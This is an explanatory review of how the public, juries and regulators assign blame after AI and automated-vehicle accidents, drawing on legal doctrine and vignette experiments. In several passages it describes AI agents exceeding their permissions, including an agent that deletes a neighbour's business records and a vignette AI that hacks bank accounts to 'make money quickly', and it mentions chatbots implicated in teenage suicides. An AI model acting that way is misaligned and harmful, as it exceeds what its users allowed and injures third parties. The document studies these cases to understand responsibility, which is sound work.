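# How Public Demand for Blame After AI Accidents Shapes Companies and Regulators

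## What blame means after an AI accident

An AI accident is an event in which an AI system or an automated vehicle causes harm, or nearly does, without anyone intending it. Several parties are usually involved. A developer builds the system, another company may run it, an operator supervises or uses it when it fails, and a public agency may have allowed it onto the road or the market. Blame is a moral judgment that one or more of these parties is at fault. People also use the word to mean only that something caused the harm, or that someone should pay for it, and much of the confusion after accidents comes from switching between these meanings.

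### One crash, four parties

Suppose a car maker is testing an automated car on public roads, using driving software it bought from a supplier. A state licensing agency gave it a permit for the test. A safety driver sits at the wheel with orders to take over if the software fails. At dusk the software mistakes a cyclist for a road sign while the driver is looking at the centre screen, and six seconds later the car kills the cyclist. Investigators then learn that the supplier had seen the same error in simulation two months earlier and had emailed the car maker about it. They also learn that the car maker had switched off the alarm that sounds when a driver looks away, because it went off too often, and that the agency's application form contained no question about known software errors.

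The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that lawyers in the English-speaking tradition usually ask about cause in two steps. They first apply the "but for" test for cause in fact, asking whether the victim would have been harmed without a given party's conduct. The driver, the supplier and the car maker all easily meet this test, and the agency arguably does too, since a better form might have stopped the permit. Because the test covers too many parties to single anyone out, courts then look for proximate cause, which has no precise definition. Judges ask, among other things, whether the harm was foreseeable and how direct the link was.

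Under one doctrine of proximate cause, a later human act can break the causal chain between an earlier party and the harm, but only if the later actor was highly culpable, usually by acting intentionally but sometimes recklessly. Negligence is not enough. A safety driver who glanced at a screen would not normally relieve the car maker of liability on this ground, but one who deliberately steered into the cyclist might. The agency is better protected, because courts usually impose no liability for failing to prevent a harm, with exceptions such as when the defendant had undertaken to prevent it.

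Moral responsibility concerns the person as well as the chain of events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, holding people responsible roughly means crediting them with certain powers and capacities and seeing their conduct as the result of using those powers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* adds the condition that matters most after an accident, which is that people can be blamed only for conduct they control. The safety driver could have looked up, and the managers who read the supplier's email had two months in which they could have paused the test.

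The software does not meet this condition. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, and that AI systems have none of these. On their view, the software caused the cyclist's death much as a hurricane destroys a harbour, the example of causal blame in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014). Philosophers set this causal sense aside when they study blame as a response to a moral agent.

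Philosophers disagree about what blame consists of. Some treat it as a judgment that the person did wrong or showed ill will. Others hold that blame requires resentment or indignation, and that without them there is only a judgment that someone is blameworthy. Still others see it as a form of protest. The philosopher Hanna Pickard points out that people can blame someone while knowing that the person does not deserve it, so the amount of blame a party attracts is poor evidence of how much it deserves. The cyclist's family may be furious with the driver, whose face is on the news, and feel nothing about an email they have never seen.

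Liability is a legal duty, set by a court or statute, to pay for a harm or be punished for it. Killoran and Park sort the usual civil routes by party: product liability for designers and developers, negligence and the duty of care for institutions that deploy a system, and contributory negligence for users, whose own carelessness counts against them. When several parties contribute to one harm, courts commonly hold each liable for all of it, so the claimant can collect from whichever can pay. Under strict liability rules, a claimant need not prove fault at all. A company may therefore owe money for an accident that few people blame it for, while an agency may owe nothing even if it is widely blamed. Settlements also lead to payment without any court deciding who was at fault. In June 2026, for example, Tesla settled a lawsuit over the 2023 death of a pedestrian in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla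 settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*).

### Three kinds of accident

Blame for a vehicle crash depends largely on how much the human still had to supervise. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes the scale the industry uses, which comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must support the operation throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver must resume control outside them. At Level 4, the level of the robotaxis now operating in several American cities, the vehicle may need no human at all. The person in the seat may therefore be a supervisor or only a passenger, and a bystander cannot tell which.

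Crashes also show how easily people mistake involvement for fault. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Tesla, reportedly in its "Full Self-Driving" mode, killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a highway in Vallejo, California, in October 2026. The headline mentioned the software mode on the day of the death, before any investigation could have established what part the software played. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) describes a collision in which a human driver rear-ended a Waymo robotaxi that, by the company's account, had stopped to yield to a pedestrian. The human driver was cited for following too closely.

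The best-known cases of harm to chatbot users concern suicide, and Killoran and Park list contributions to teenage suicide among the harms in which AI systems have been implicated. These cases leave no physical wreckage to examine, and the "but for" test is hard to apply because nobody can know what the user would have done without the chatbot. The doctrine of the broken chain is also hard to apply. A later person's deliberate act, such as the user's, can free an earlier party from responsibility, but only if the later person is a responsible agent, which rules out the very young, and the earlier party did not supply the motive. A claim that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide bears on both conditions.

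An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, often with access to files, accounts or other software. An accident occurs when the agent does something outside the task or the permissions its user gave it. Killoran and Park cite outages at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, which a February 2026 news report attributed to an AI coding tool and Amazon attributed to user error. The operator in such a case may have given one instruction and not watched the agent carry it out. Control over the outcome lies largely in earlier decisions about which systems the agent could reach and which actions needed a human's approval.

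Collections of cases often mix accidents with deliberate misuse. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports, counts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and found 41 Tesla crashes, but also many deepfake scams, in which the person using the software meant to do harm.

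### Who asks for blame, and what they want

Evidence from medicine suggests that victims and their families often want other things more than money. *Review of Medical Malpractice Issues in Malaysia under Tort Litigation System* cites a survey on reasons for suing in which money ranked fourth, behind disclosure, an apology and the prevention of future errors. The review cites the survey second-hand, and the survey concerns doctors, so it can only hint at how families behave after an AI accident. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* notes that some patients may sue simply to learn whether negligence occurred. That motive should be at least as strong when the software logs belong to the company under suspicion. The same paper lists the purposes of malpractice law as deterrence, punishment and compensation, but not explanation, so a family that mainly wants to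 know what happened must ask through a process with other aims.

Reporters also want an explanation the same day, and their choice of names can decide for readers who was responsible. The ABC7 San Francisco headline *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) names only one company, Waymo. By Waymo's account, another car hit the woman and then swerved into the robotaxi. Waymo has an interest in that version, and the headline is accurate, but someone who reads only the headline will probably associate the pedestrian's injuries with the robotaxi.

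After an accident, legislators look for something they can prevent by law, while the public may blame institutions that had little to do with the harm if nobody can identify the person who did it. Richards and colleagues traced this demand for blame through a case in Westfield, New Jersey, where students circulated AI-made nude images of female classmates. The case was abuse, not an accident, but it shows how blame can spread. Parents wrote to one another, then pressed the school, which promised to teach students about misuse. The police opened an investigation but recovered no images, the local council took up the matter, and commentators called for new laws. The images dated from the summer, outside the school's jurisdiction, but people still expected a strong response from the school.

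Prosecutors seek punishment and need a defendant whose guilt they can prove beyond reasonable doubt. This favours cases where one person made a visible lapse at a particular moment over cases that involve a long series of corporate decisions. Juries judge last, after hearing evidence from both sides that reporters and legislators did not have when they formed their views. In criminal trials they convict or acquit, and in American civil trials they can award compensation and sometimes punitive damages.

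The demand for an explanation conflicts with the demand for punishment. An explanation depends on people who were close to the accident speaking freely, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to keep quiet. The Malaysian review describes this problem in hospitals, where doctors fear that an apology will count as an admission of negligence.

### Scapegoating

Scapegoating means moving blame onto a party less at fault in a way that shields those more at fault. Killoran and Park stress that the target is weaker than the people it protects. The target can be a person, as in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone, where an operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. It can also be software, as when a company's managers say that "the algorithm" made the decision.

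A charge of scapegoating needs a test, because without one it is just another way of blaming somebody. The most workable test compares each party's share of the blame with its share of control and knowledge. Control means what the party could have done differently in the time it had, and knowledge means what it knew or should have known. In the invented crash described earlier, suppose members of the public divide 100 points of blame by giving 70 to the safety driver, 20 to the car maker and 10 to the supplier. A panel of engineers, judging who could have prevented the death and who knew of the danger, gives the driver 25, the car maker 55, the supplier 15 and the agency 5. By this test, the public gives the driver 45 points too many and the car maker 35 too few.

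The arithmetic is more precise than the ideas behind it. No instrument measures control, and two panels could divide the points differently. Blame is also not a fixed sum, since a person can fully blame both the driver and the car maker, just as courts can hold both liable for the whole harm. A large gap between blame and control, or an order of blame that reverses the order of control, is better evidence of misplaced blame than any exact figure. A gap alone shows only that the blame is misplaced, perhaps because the public has not heard about the email. To establish scapegoating, an investigator would also have to show that the misplacement protects the car maker, and that somebody moved the blame or knowingly left it there.

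Richards and colleagues found that firms responding to reporters or regulators about an incident often blamed a third party or the user. After a hospital's algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Customers did have some control. But the developer had published the misleading accuracy figures they relied on, and judged by what it knew, its share of the blame was large.

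Sometimes people dispute who controlled a decision, and nobody can apply the test until that is settled. In 2023 families of dead patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm, nH Predict, to refuse care that physicians had approved, and that it knew the tool had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision and used the tool only as a guide. If the families are right, pointing to the reviewers shields the company from blame, but if UnitedHealth is right, people who blame the algorithm have the wrong target.

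### The agencies that respond

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, it sets standards, investigates defects and can require recalls. Since 2021 it has also required manufacturers to report qualifying crashes in which automated technology was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. States remain responsible for licensing drivers, registering vehicles and setting liability rules, which is why the invented crash involves a state agency.

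The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, while NHTSA handles recalls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the NTSB determines an accident's probable cause and does not investigate to establish anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an accident may expose failings in the system the department oversees. In the invented crash, the board could criticise the licensing agency's form as well as the driver's glance.

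The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to investigate those developers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The office also runs a complaint tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

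### From one accident to the next

Blame affects safety through a chain of decisions that starts with the choice of whom to blame. In the invented crash, that choice comes early, because police and reporters have the driver's name within hours, while NHTSA's investigations generally take between 4 and 18 months. The car maker then decides whether to publish the supplier's email, say nothing or point to the driver. Engineers elsewhere watch what happens to the people who wrote things down, and some will report less to their managers, to regulators or to shared databases. Regulators act on the information that still reaches them, under pressure from whoever is angriest, and their decisions affect the conditions of the next accident.

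The stages overlap in practice. A legal duty to report a crash begins whether or not anyone has chosen a target for blame, and a company may not respond even when the target is obvious. In the AI Incident Database, Richards and colleagues found that the same company developed and ran the system in almost 45% of incidents, but in only 33% of those with a recorded response. Both the developer and the company running the system were unknown in 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses, mostly because victims and legislators had reacted. The database depends on English-language press coverage and what a few editors submit, so these figures describe only the recorded incidents.

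Who or what people blame for one accident can affect the next. If they blame only the safety driver, the car maker hires another one and leaves the alarm off. If they blame the car maker, it turns the alarm back on, but the next supplier may hesitate to put a known error in an email. If they blame automated cars in general, the state may suspend every test, including those of companies whose software would have recognised the cyclist.

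## How people decide whom to blame

Psychologists mainly use vignettes, which are short invented accounts of an accident, to study how people decide whom to blame. Participants read one and rate how much blame each party deserves. Because the researchers write the account, they can change one fact, such as whether a person or a computer was driving, and see how the ratings change.

### The Path Model of Blame

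Much of this research builds on the Path Model of Blame from *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014). In this model, people work through a few questions in order, and each answer determines whether they need to ask the next.

Blame begins when someone notices an event that breaks a norm, such as a death on the road. People then look for an agent, meaning a person or group, who caused it. If they find none, they may still feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. The agent must also be able to understand norms and adjust its conduct to them, which is why people excuse infants. Next, people judge whether the agent acted intentionally. If it did, they consider its reasons, so self-defence lowers blame and selfishness raises it. If it did not, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether it could have (capacity). Capacity includes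 being able to foresee the event and being physically able to stop it. In an earlier version of the theory, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) explained that the order matters because asking about intention is pointless if no agent caused the event.

AI accidents are unintended, so blame for them should depend mostly on obligation and capacity. People tend to judge obligation first because that takes less information. Everyone knows that drivers must not hit pedestrians, but judging whether a particular driver could have stopped requires facts about speed, light and attention. In the invented crash, one news report is enough to show that the safety driver had orders to watch the road and six seconds to look up. The car maker also had a duty and two months to act on it, but nobody outside the company can know that without the supplier's email. If the model is right, people will blame the driver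 first and the car maker only as documents come out.

Malle and his co-authors distinguish blame from anger because blame requires reasons. A person can be angry without knowing why, but it would be odd to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." People keep reasons ready because others may ask for them, and these reasons concern cause, intention, duty and ability. People may still reach a verdict first and find reasons afterwards, as some of the mock jurors described later seem to have done.

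The separate steps in Malle and his colleagues' model of blame have better evidence than the model as a whole. Earlier experiments showed that people blame intentional harms more than unintentional ones, and that they blame a driver more for a freak accident when the account draws attention to a precaution such as a seat belt. Malle and his colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence on obligation, because most studies hold it constant. Niemi and Young replied in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (2014) that their own research concerned cases that may be exceptions to standard models of blame.

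The model fits machines badly, because a machine can cause a death but does not understand norms. People still give machines high blame ratings. *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people reason about machines as they do about people. The 2,647 online participants each read that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car at a busy intersection and injured its driver. Knowing only that, they blamed the self-driving car slightly more, at 64.0 on a 100-point scale against 59.8 for the taxi driver. They then learned whether the driver or car wanted the crash, intended it, could foresee it, was capable of preventing it and had tried to. After learning all five facts, they gave more blame overall, and the gap between human and machine disappeared.

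Most of the facts moved blame in the direction the model predicts. Intention raised blame by about 12 points for the human and 6 for the car, and an attempt to prevent the crash lowered it. The exception was that participants blamed drivers and cars that lacked the ability to prevent the crash 4.6 points more than those that had it, perhaps because they thought an incapable driver should not have been on the road. The experiment suggests that part of the extra blame for a machine comes from missing information, and the public has little information on the first day after an accident.

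### Judging after the fact

Judgments of capacity are especially unreliable because people make them when they already know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. In the classic experiment, which Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Participants who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who read the same facts but were told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the result did not remove the effect.

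Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the risks were known in advance. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with the case of a surgeon who operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of such patients die from the operation. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the decision nearly a point lower when the patient died than when he lived, although the surgeon knew the same things in both cases.

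Both biases would hurt the car maker in the invented crash. Its managers may have received dozens of error reports in the same two months, and only after the death does anyone know which one mattered. Hindsight makes that report look like an obvious warning. Someone who accepts that the risk was small may still condemn the decision to keep testing because a cyclist died, even though they would have barely objected to the decision if the same error had happened on an empty road. These biases also affect the experiments on AI accidents, because their vignettes describe a harm that has already happened. Juries and the public also assign blame after the harm.

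### One driver or two

Two of the best-known experiments on automated cars appear to contradict each other. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied cars under shared control, in which a primary driver drives and a secondary driver monitors and steps in. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and in every scenario the car killed a pedestrian. In the first study, 786 Americans recruited on Amazon's online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings.

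In some vignettes, the primary driver steered correctly and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated the driver who erred about 64 points higher than the other, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. In other vignettes, the primary driver kept to a fatal course and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both were wrong. Participants then rated the machine about 17 points lower than the human, whichever of the two was monitoring. They were lenient toward the machine only because a human was present. A machine supervised by another machine scored 68, while one supervised by a human scored 57.2.

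A second study compared shared control with a fully automated car. The machine scored 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 when a human supervised it and 48.5 when it supervised a human. The gap between human and machine appeared in every later study, but its size varied greatly. It was about 4 points when the car had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and about 11 when participants read realistic newspaper articles. It was 2.6 points in the last study, which used similar articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans.

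Awad and his co-authors concluded that juries would tend to absolve manufacturers when the human and automated drivers both err, and that regulators might need to set standards. Their result points in that direction, since 33 of 40 demographic groups in the national sample blamed the human more. But the gap was 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, which is weak support for a prediction about verdicts.

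*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found the opposite, with participants blaming automated cars more than human drivers overall. The participants, 198 in one study and 317 in another, read five or six stories in which a single driver made a mistake and crashed. Each participant judged only human drivers or only automated cars. Some situations were simple, some were complex in a way that should be hard for a human, and in the larger study some were novel, which should be hard for a machine. In that study, blame averaged about 73 points per story in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants took difficulty into account for both kinds of driver.

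Franklin and his co-authors could not confirm that higher expectations explain why people blame machines more, because participants thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake. But participants gave that rating after the crash stories, which the researchers acknowledge could have influenced it. They leave open the possibility that people demand a higher standard from machines even while expecting them to fall short of it.

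Differences in study design explain most of the contradiction. Franklin's participants judged a single driver, while Awad's rated two side by side, which invites comparison. In the vignettes where both drivers failed, the human also had a clear duty to watch the road, which made them an obvious person to blame. Awad's own figures connect the two findings, since the machine's score was 16 to 27 points lower in the two shared-control cars than in the fully automated one. People can judge a machine harshly when it drives alone and still shift blame away from it when a human is involved.

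Foreseeability probably matters too. Stojilović and his co-authors describe a 2021 experiment in which participants blamed the automated car more than a human driver in five of six scenarios. The exception was a car that passed a stopped bus and hit people crossing in front of it. The experimenters suggested that a human would know people might be crossing in front of a stopped bus.

### More than two parties

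Researchers still disagree about whether people blame the human for being human or only for having broken a rule. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, human or machine, and the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Avery (2022), however, found that people treated humans and machines differently in handoffs, where one driver or system passes control to another. People eligible for jury service put more fault on a human who took over from a machine than on the machine, its developers or the company responsible for it. When a human handed over to another human, they divided the fault evenly. Avery calls this fumble bias, and also found that people assigned more fault to whatever they saw as having more moral capacity. That fits the step in the Path Model where people decide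 whether the cause is the kind of thing they can blame.

The Path Model explains a Dutch finding less well. According to TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame on the driver while recognising that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. The model predicts that people blame someone less when that person lacks the capacity to prevent harm, so the driver's share should have been smaller. Perhaps participants gave more weight to the driver's formal duty to stay alert.

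People still blame companies, however. When Stojilović and his co-authors asked about the company directly, participants rated its blame at 68.4 out of 100 if it was behind the self-driving car, against 34.8 if it employed the taxi driver. They also blamed the injured victim somewhat more when the other car was automated, at 26.3 against 20.9. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming the company more did not require blaming anyone else less. After a crash involving a self-driving car, people seem to assign more blame in total as well as divide it differently.

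The company's share of the blame also depends on how much the human had to do with the harm. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (published online in 2024), McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared people who drove a car with people who used an automated one, and human soldiers with soldiers who left the task to a robot. Participants put less blame on those who had handed over the task. The less involved the human was, or the less they knew about the programming that led to the harm, the more blame participants shifted to other parties. At the extreme, a passenger in a robotaxi has neither the duty nor the means to prevent a crash, so the Path Model gives no reason to blame them.

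It is still unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. Awad and his co-authors mention that participants might think the machine deserves punishment, might be using it as a stand-in for the company or might mean only that it caused the death. Participants gave the car and the company similar ratings, which is perhaps evidence that they were using the car as a stand-in.

### An AI that chooses a harmful means

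In a car crash, the human and the machine usually share the goal of arriving safely. But an AI agent can accept a harmless goal and pursue it in a way its user would never have approved. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and the system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. On 100-point scales, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45.0. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 versus 38.1).

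A second study varied how much the user, Brown, specified. When he told the system to break into the bank, participants blamed him at 86.7 and the AI at 47.4. When he asked only for money, as before, the figures were 49.7 for him and 73.7 for the AI. They barely changed when he merely mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign and the AI set the goal itself. Blame depended on who had chosen the crime, and it made no measurable difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal.

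Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the bank. Participants blamed the human at about 94, some 20 points more than they had blamed the AI for the same decision. They blamed the AI at about 26 for its harmless request, roughly half as much as they had blamed Brown for his. So people blame an AI heavily when it chooses the harmful means, but they blame a human in the same role even more.

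In one version of the story, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger, and participants rated it about as causally important as the AI. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but left those of the AI much the same. In another version, the developer had run the tests, learned that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both versions, which suggests that they did not accept ignorance as an excuse when the company had chosen not to test. The comparison is imperfect because the user was malicious in the version with the ignored tests and innocent in the other.

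Participants also blamed the user less when the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. They rated the tool's blame at 79.3 and the model's at 69.9. The user's rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2, though his conduct was the same, because naming more components gives people more things to blame.

These results depend heavily on the story's wording. In the story, the AI "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts, so readers do not have to judge for themselves whether it acted intentionally, which is the decisive question in the Path Model. In a real case, the victims might describe the same behaviour as a product defect, while the developer might call it misuse. A jury would have to choose between these accounts before it could assign blame.

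### When jurors can no longer blame the AI

A court cannot order an AI system to pay, because the system is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the blame people would otherwise place on the system. They recruited 199 Americans through the online research platform Prolific to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases involving generative AI, in which a victim had lost $100,000 and was suing the AI's user and the company that had developed and deployed it. In one, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduced passages for strangers, and the friend lost a book deal. In another, an agent asked to fix a slow restaurant website deleted a neighbour's business records from a shared server. In the other two, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and a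 friend made an AI-written diet plan dangerous.

The study concerned legal fault, so participants first learned three tests for it: lack of reasonable care, but-for causation and foreseeability. In the first phase, they divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the user, the developer and the AI system. In the second phase, they learned that the AI could bear no fault and divided the points again among the other three.

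About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case, and a quarter of all allocations gave it some. Participants blamed the AI much more often in the novel and server cases, where the developer had contributed to the harm, than in the other two. Some treated the AI as separate from its developer. One gave it 65 points for deleting the records and declined to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 in the same case but reasoned that the AI could delete files only if the developer's settings allowed it.

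Three participants started with the same division of blame in the case of the novel: 10 points to the author, 40 to the developer, 35 to the editor who had uploaded the file and 15 to the AI. The table shows their second allocations and what each would mean for the author's $100,000 if the author's own fault reduced the award in proportion and each defendant owed only its own share.

| Where the AI's 15 points went | Author | Developer | Editor | Most the author can recover | If the editor has no money |
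|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the developer | 10 | 55 | 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| To all three in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| To the author and the editor, with the developer's share cut | 25 | 30 | 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The proportional figures divide each original share by the 85 points that did not belong to the AI, so the editor's 35 becomes 35/85, or about 41%. In the last row, the author and the editor together gained 25 points, 15 from the AI and 10 from the developer, whose share of fault fell when the AI was removed from the case. An author who could collect only from the developer would receive $25,000 less in the last row than in the first.

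Nguyen and his co-authors call this movement of fault "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. If the developer ought to take over all the fault the AI would have borne, as an employer answers for an employee, then fault leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI, or 73%. If it is fair for everyone's share to grow in proportion, fault leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. The larger figure depends on a legal position the researchers do not fully commit to, and American courts commonly use proportional division when one wrongdoer cannot pay. By the second measure, leakage occurred in about one in fifteen of all the allocations in the study. A victim in such a case would lose money, but most mock jurors assigned the AI no blame that could leak.

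The study also tested the Path Model, which predicted who got more blame much better than it predicted how much they got. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. When their answers put one party higher on the model's scale than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when shares were reassigned at random. When a participant gave identical answers for two parties, the parties' shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random.

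### Liability cliffs

A small change in someone's share of the fault can cause a large change in how much money the victim receives. Under contributory negligence, which a few American states still apply, a victim with 1% of the fault recovers nothing. Under joint and several liability, a defendant with 1% may have to pay the whole award if the others cannot. Many states use milder versions in which the jump comes at 50% or 51%. Nguyen and his co-authors called these jumps liability cliffs and suspected that jurors who knew about one would adjust the percentages so that the victim would be paid.

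In the third phase, two-thirds of the participants learned a rule with a cliff, while the rest learned only rules without one. All then divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe. Only 10 of the 258 allocations by participants who had learned a cliff rule crossed the cliff, nine in the victim's favour, compared with 3 of 131 among the others. None of the four cliff rules had a significant effect alone, but when pooled they raised the share of allocations on the victim's side by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. The test was weak for contributory negligence, because only 14 of the 58 allocations under that rule had begun with the victim at 1 to 20% fault, close enough to the cliff for a small change to matter.

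The few participants whose revised fault percentages crossed the threshold for an award did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49, which raised the possible award from nothing to $51,000 under the rule that participant had learned, and called it "a small adjustment". Another, under contributory negligence, cut the novelist's fault from 20 to 0 after reconsidering what the novelist could have foreseen. A third raised the developer's fault from 10 to 51 by supposing that it might have promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the vignette never suggested. These cases are too few to be more than illustrations, but in the last two, the participants reached a different result by changing an answer about foreseeability or duty, and could still give the kind of reasons the Path Model describes.

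Because cliffs rarely changed findings of fault, the researchers propose joint and several liability for developers and users who handle generative AI carelessly. A victim could then collect the full award from the developer even if the jury had shifted fault to a user with no money. The rule would not help in the 23 allocations where the AI's fault shifted only to the victim.

### From vignettes to juries and publics

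Vignette studies isolate causes well because researchers randomly assign people to stories that differ in one detail, so a difference in ratings comes from that detail. They provide strong evidence that a machine gets less blame when a human shares control, and that an AI gets more when it chose the harmful means itself. They are much less reliable for measuring how much blame people assign. The gap Awad found ranged from about 17 points to under 3 depending on the sample and the presentation, and ratings on separate scales do not translate into the percentages that juries assign.

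Survey samples also differ from juries. Nguyen and his co-authors admitted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey did not finish it. The rest worked alone from a paragraph of agreed facts, whereas jurors see witnesses and an injured person, hear lawyers dispute the facts and must persuade one another. In a trial over the novel, for instance, the developer would probably dispute that the leaked passages came from the editor's upload.

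Public reactions are even further removed from the experiments because, as Awad and his co-authors acknowledge, people hear about real accidents with emotional detail and alongside the opinions of commentators and community leaders. Franklin and his co-authors argue that hearing others' opinions could magnify small differences in blame, because people tend to adopt the majority view around them. Who gets more blame would then matter more than how much more they get. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. Awad's team also cites press coverage of two early fatal crashes, which focused on the human driver, as a sign that their findings apply outside the experiments. Two crashes are a small sample, and reporters could get facts about the drivers more easily than about the software.

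Some evidence on liability cliffs comes from real juries. Nguyen and his co-authors cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so bars any award. The comparison is observational, and the cases that reach trial may differ between states. If the effect is real, a jury deliberating over an injured person may be more willing to adjust its findings on fault than someone filling in an online form.

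## When the human operator is blamed

In the vignette experiments, participants blamed a machine less when a human shared control of it. Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist, had already described a similar tendency in real accidents. She called it the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that folds in a collision to protect the people inside. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

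### Control moves and responsibility stays

The idea grew out of Elish and Tim Hwang's study of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. They found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying, as Elish explained in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016). Under a decades-old US aviation rule, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system left that can have malfunctioned.

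Her main examples predate today's AI. In March 1979 two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, trying to clear a clogged pipe, accidentally stopped water from circulating through part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through, because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

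Newspapers blamed the accident on human error, and a presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". But the commission also described systemic problems at the plant. Managers had kept the reactor running even though the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disengaged and left the pilots in a flight mode without the usual protection against a stall. Airbus had already begun replacing the tubes on this model because of icing. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so lowering the nose made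 it sound again. Neither pilot could tell from his control stick what the other was doing. French investigators cited the crew's responses, training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

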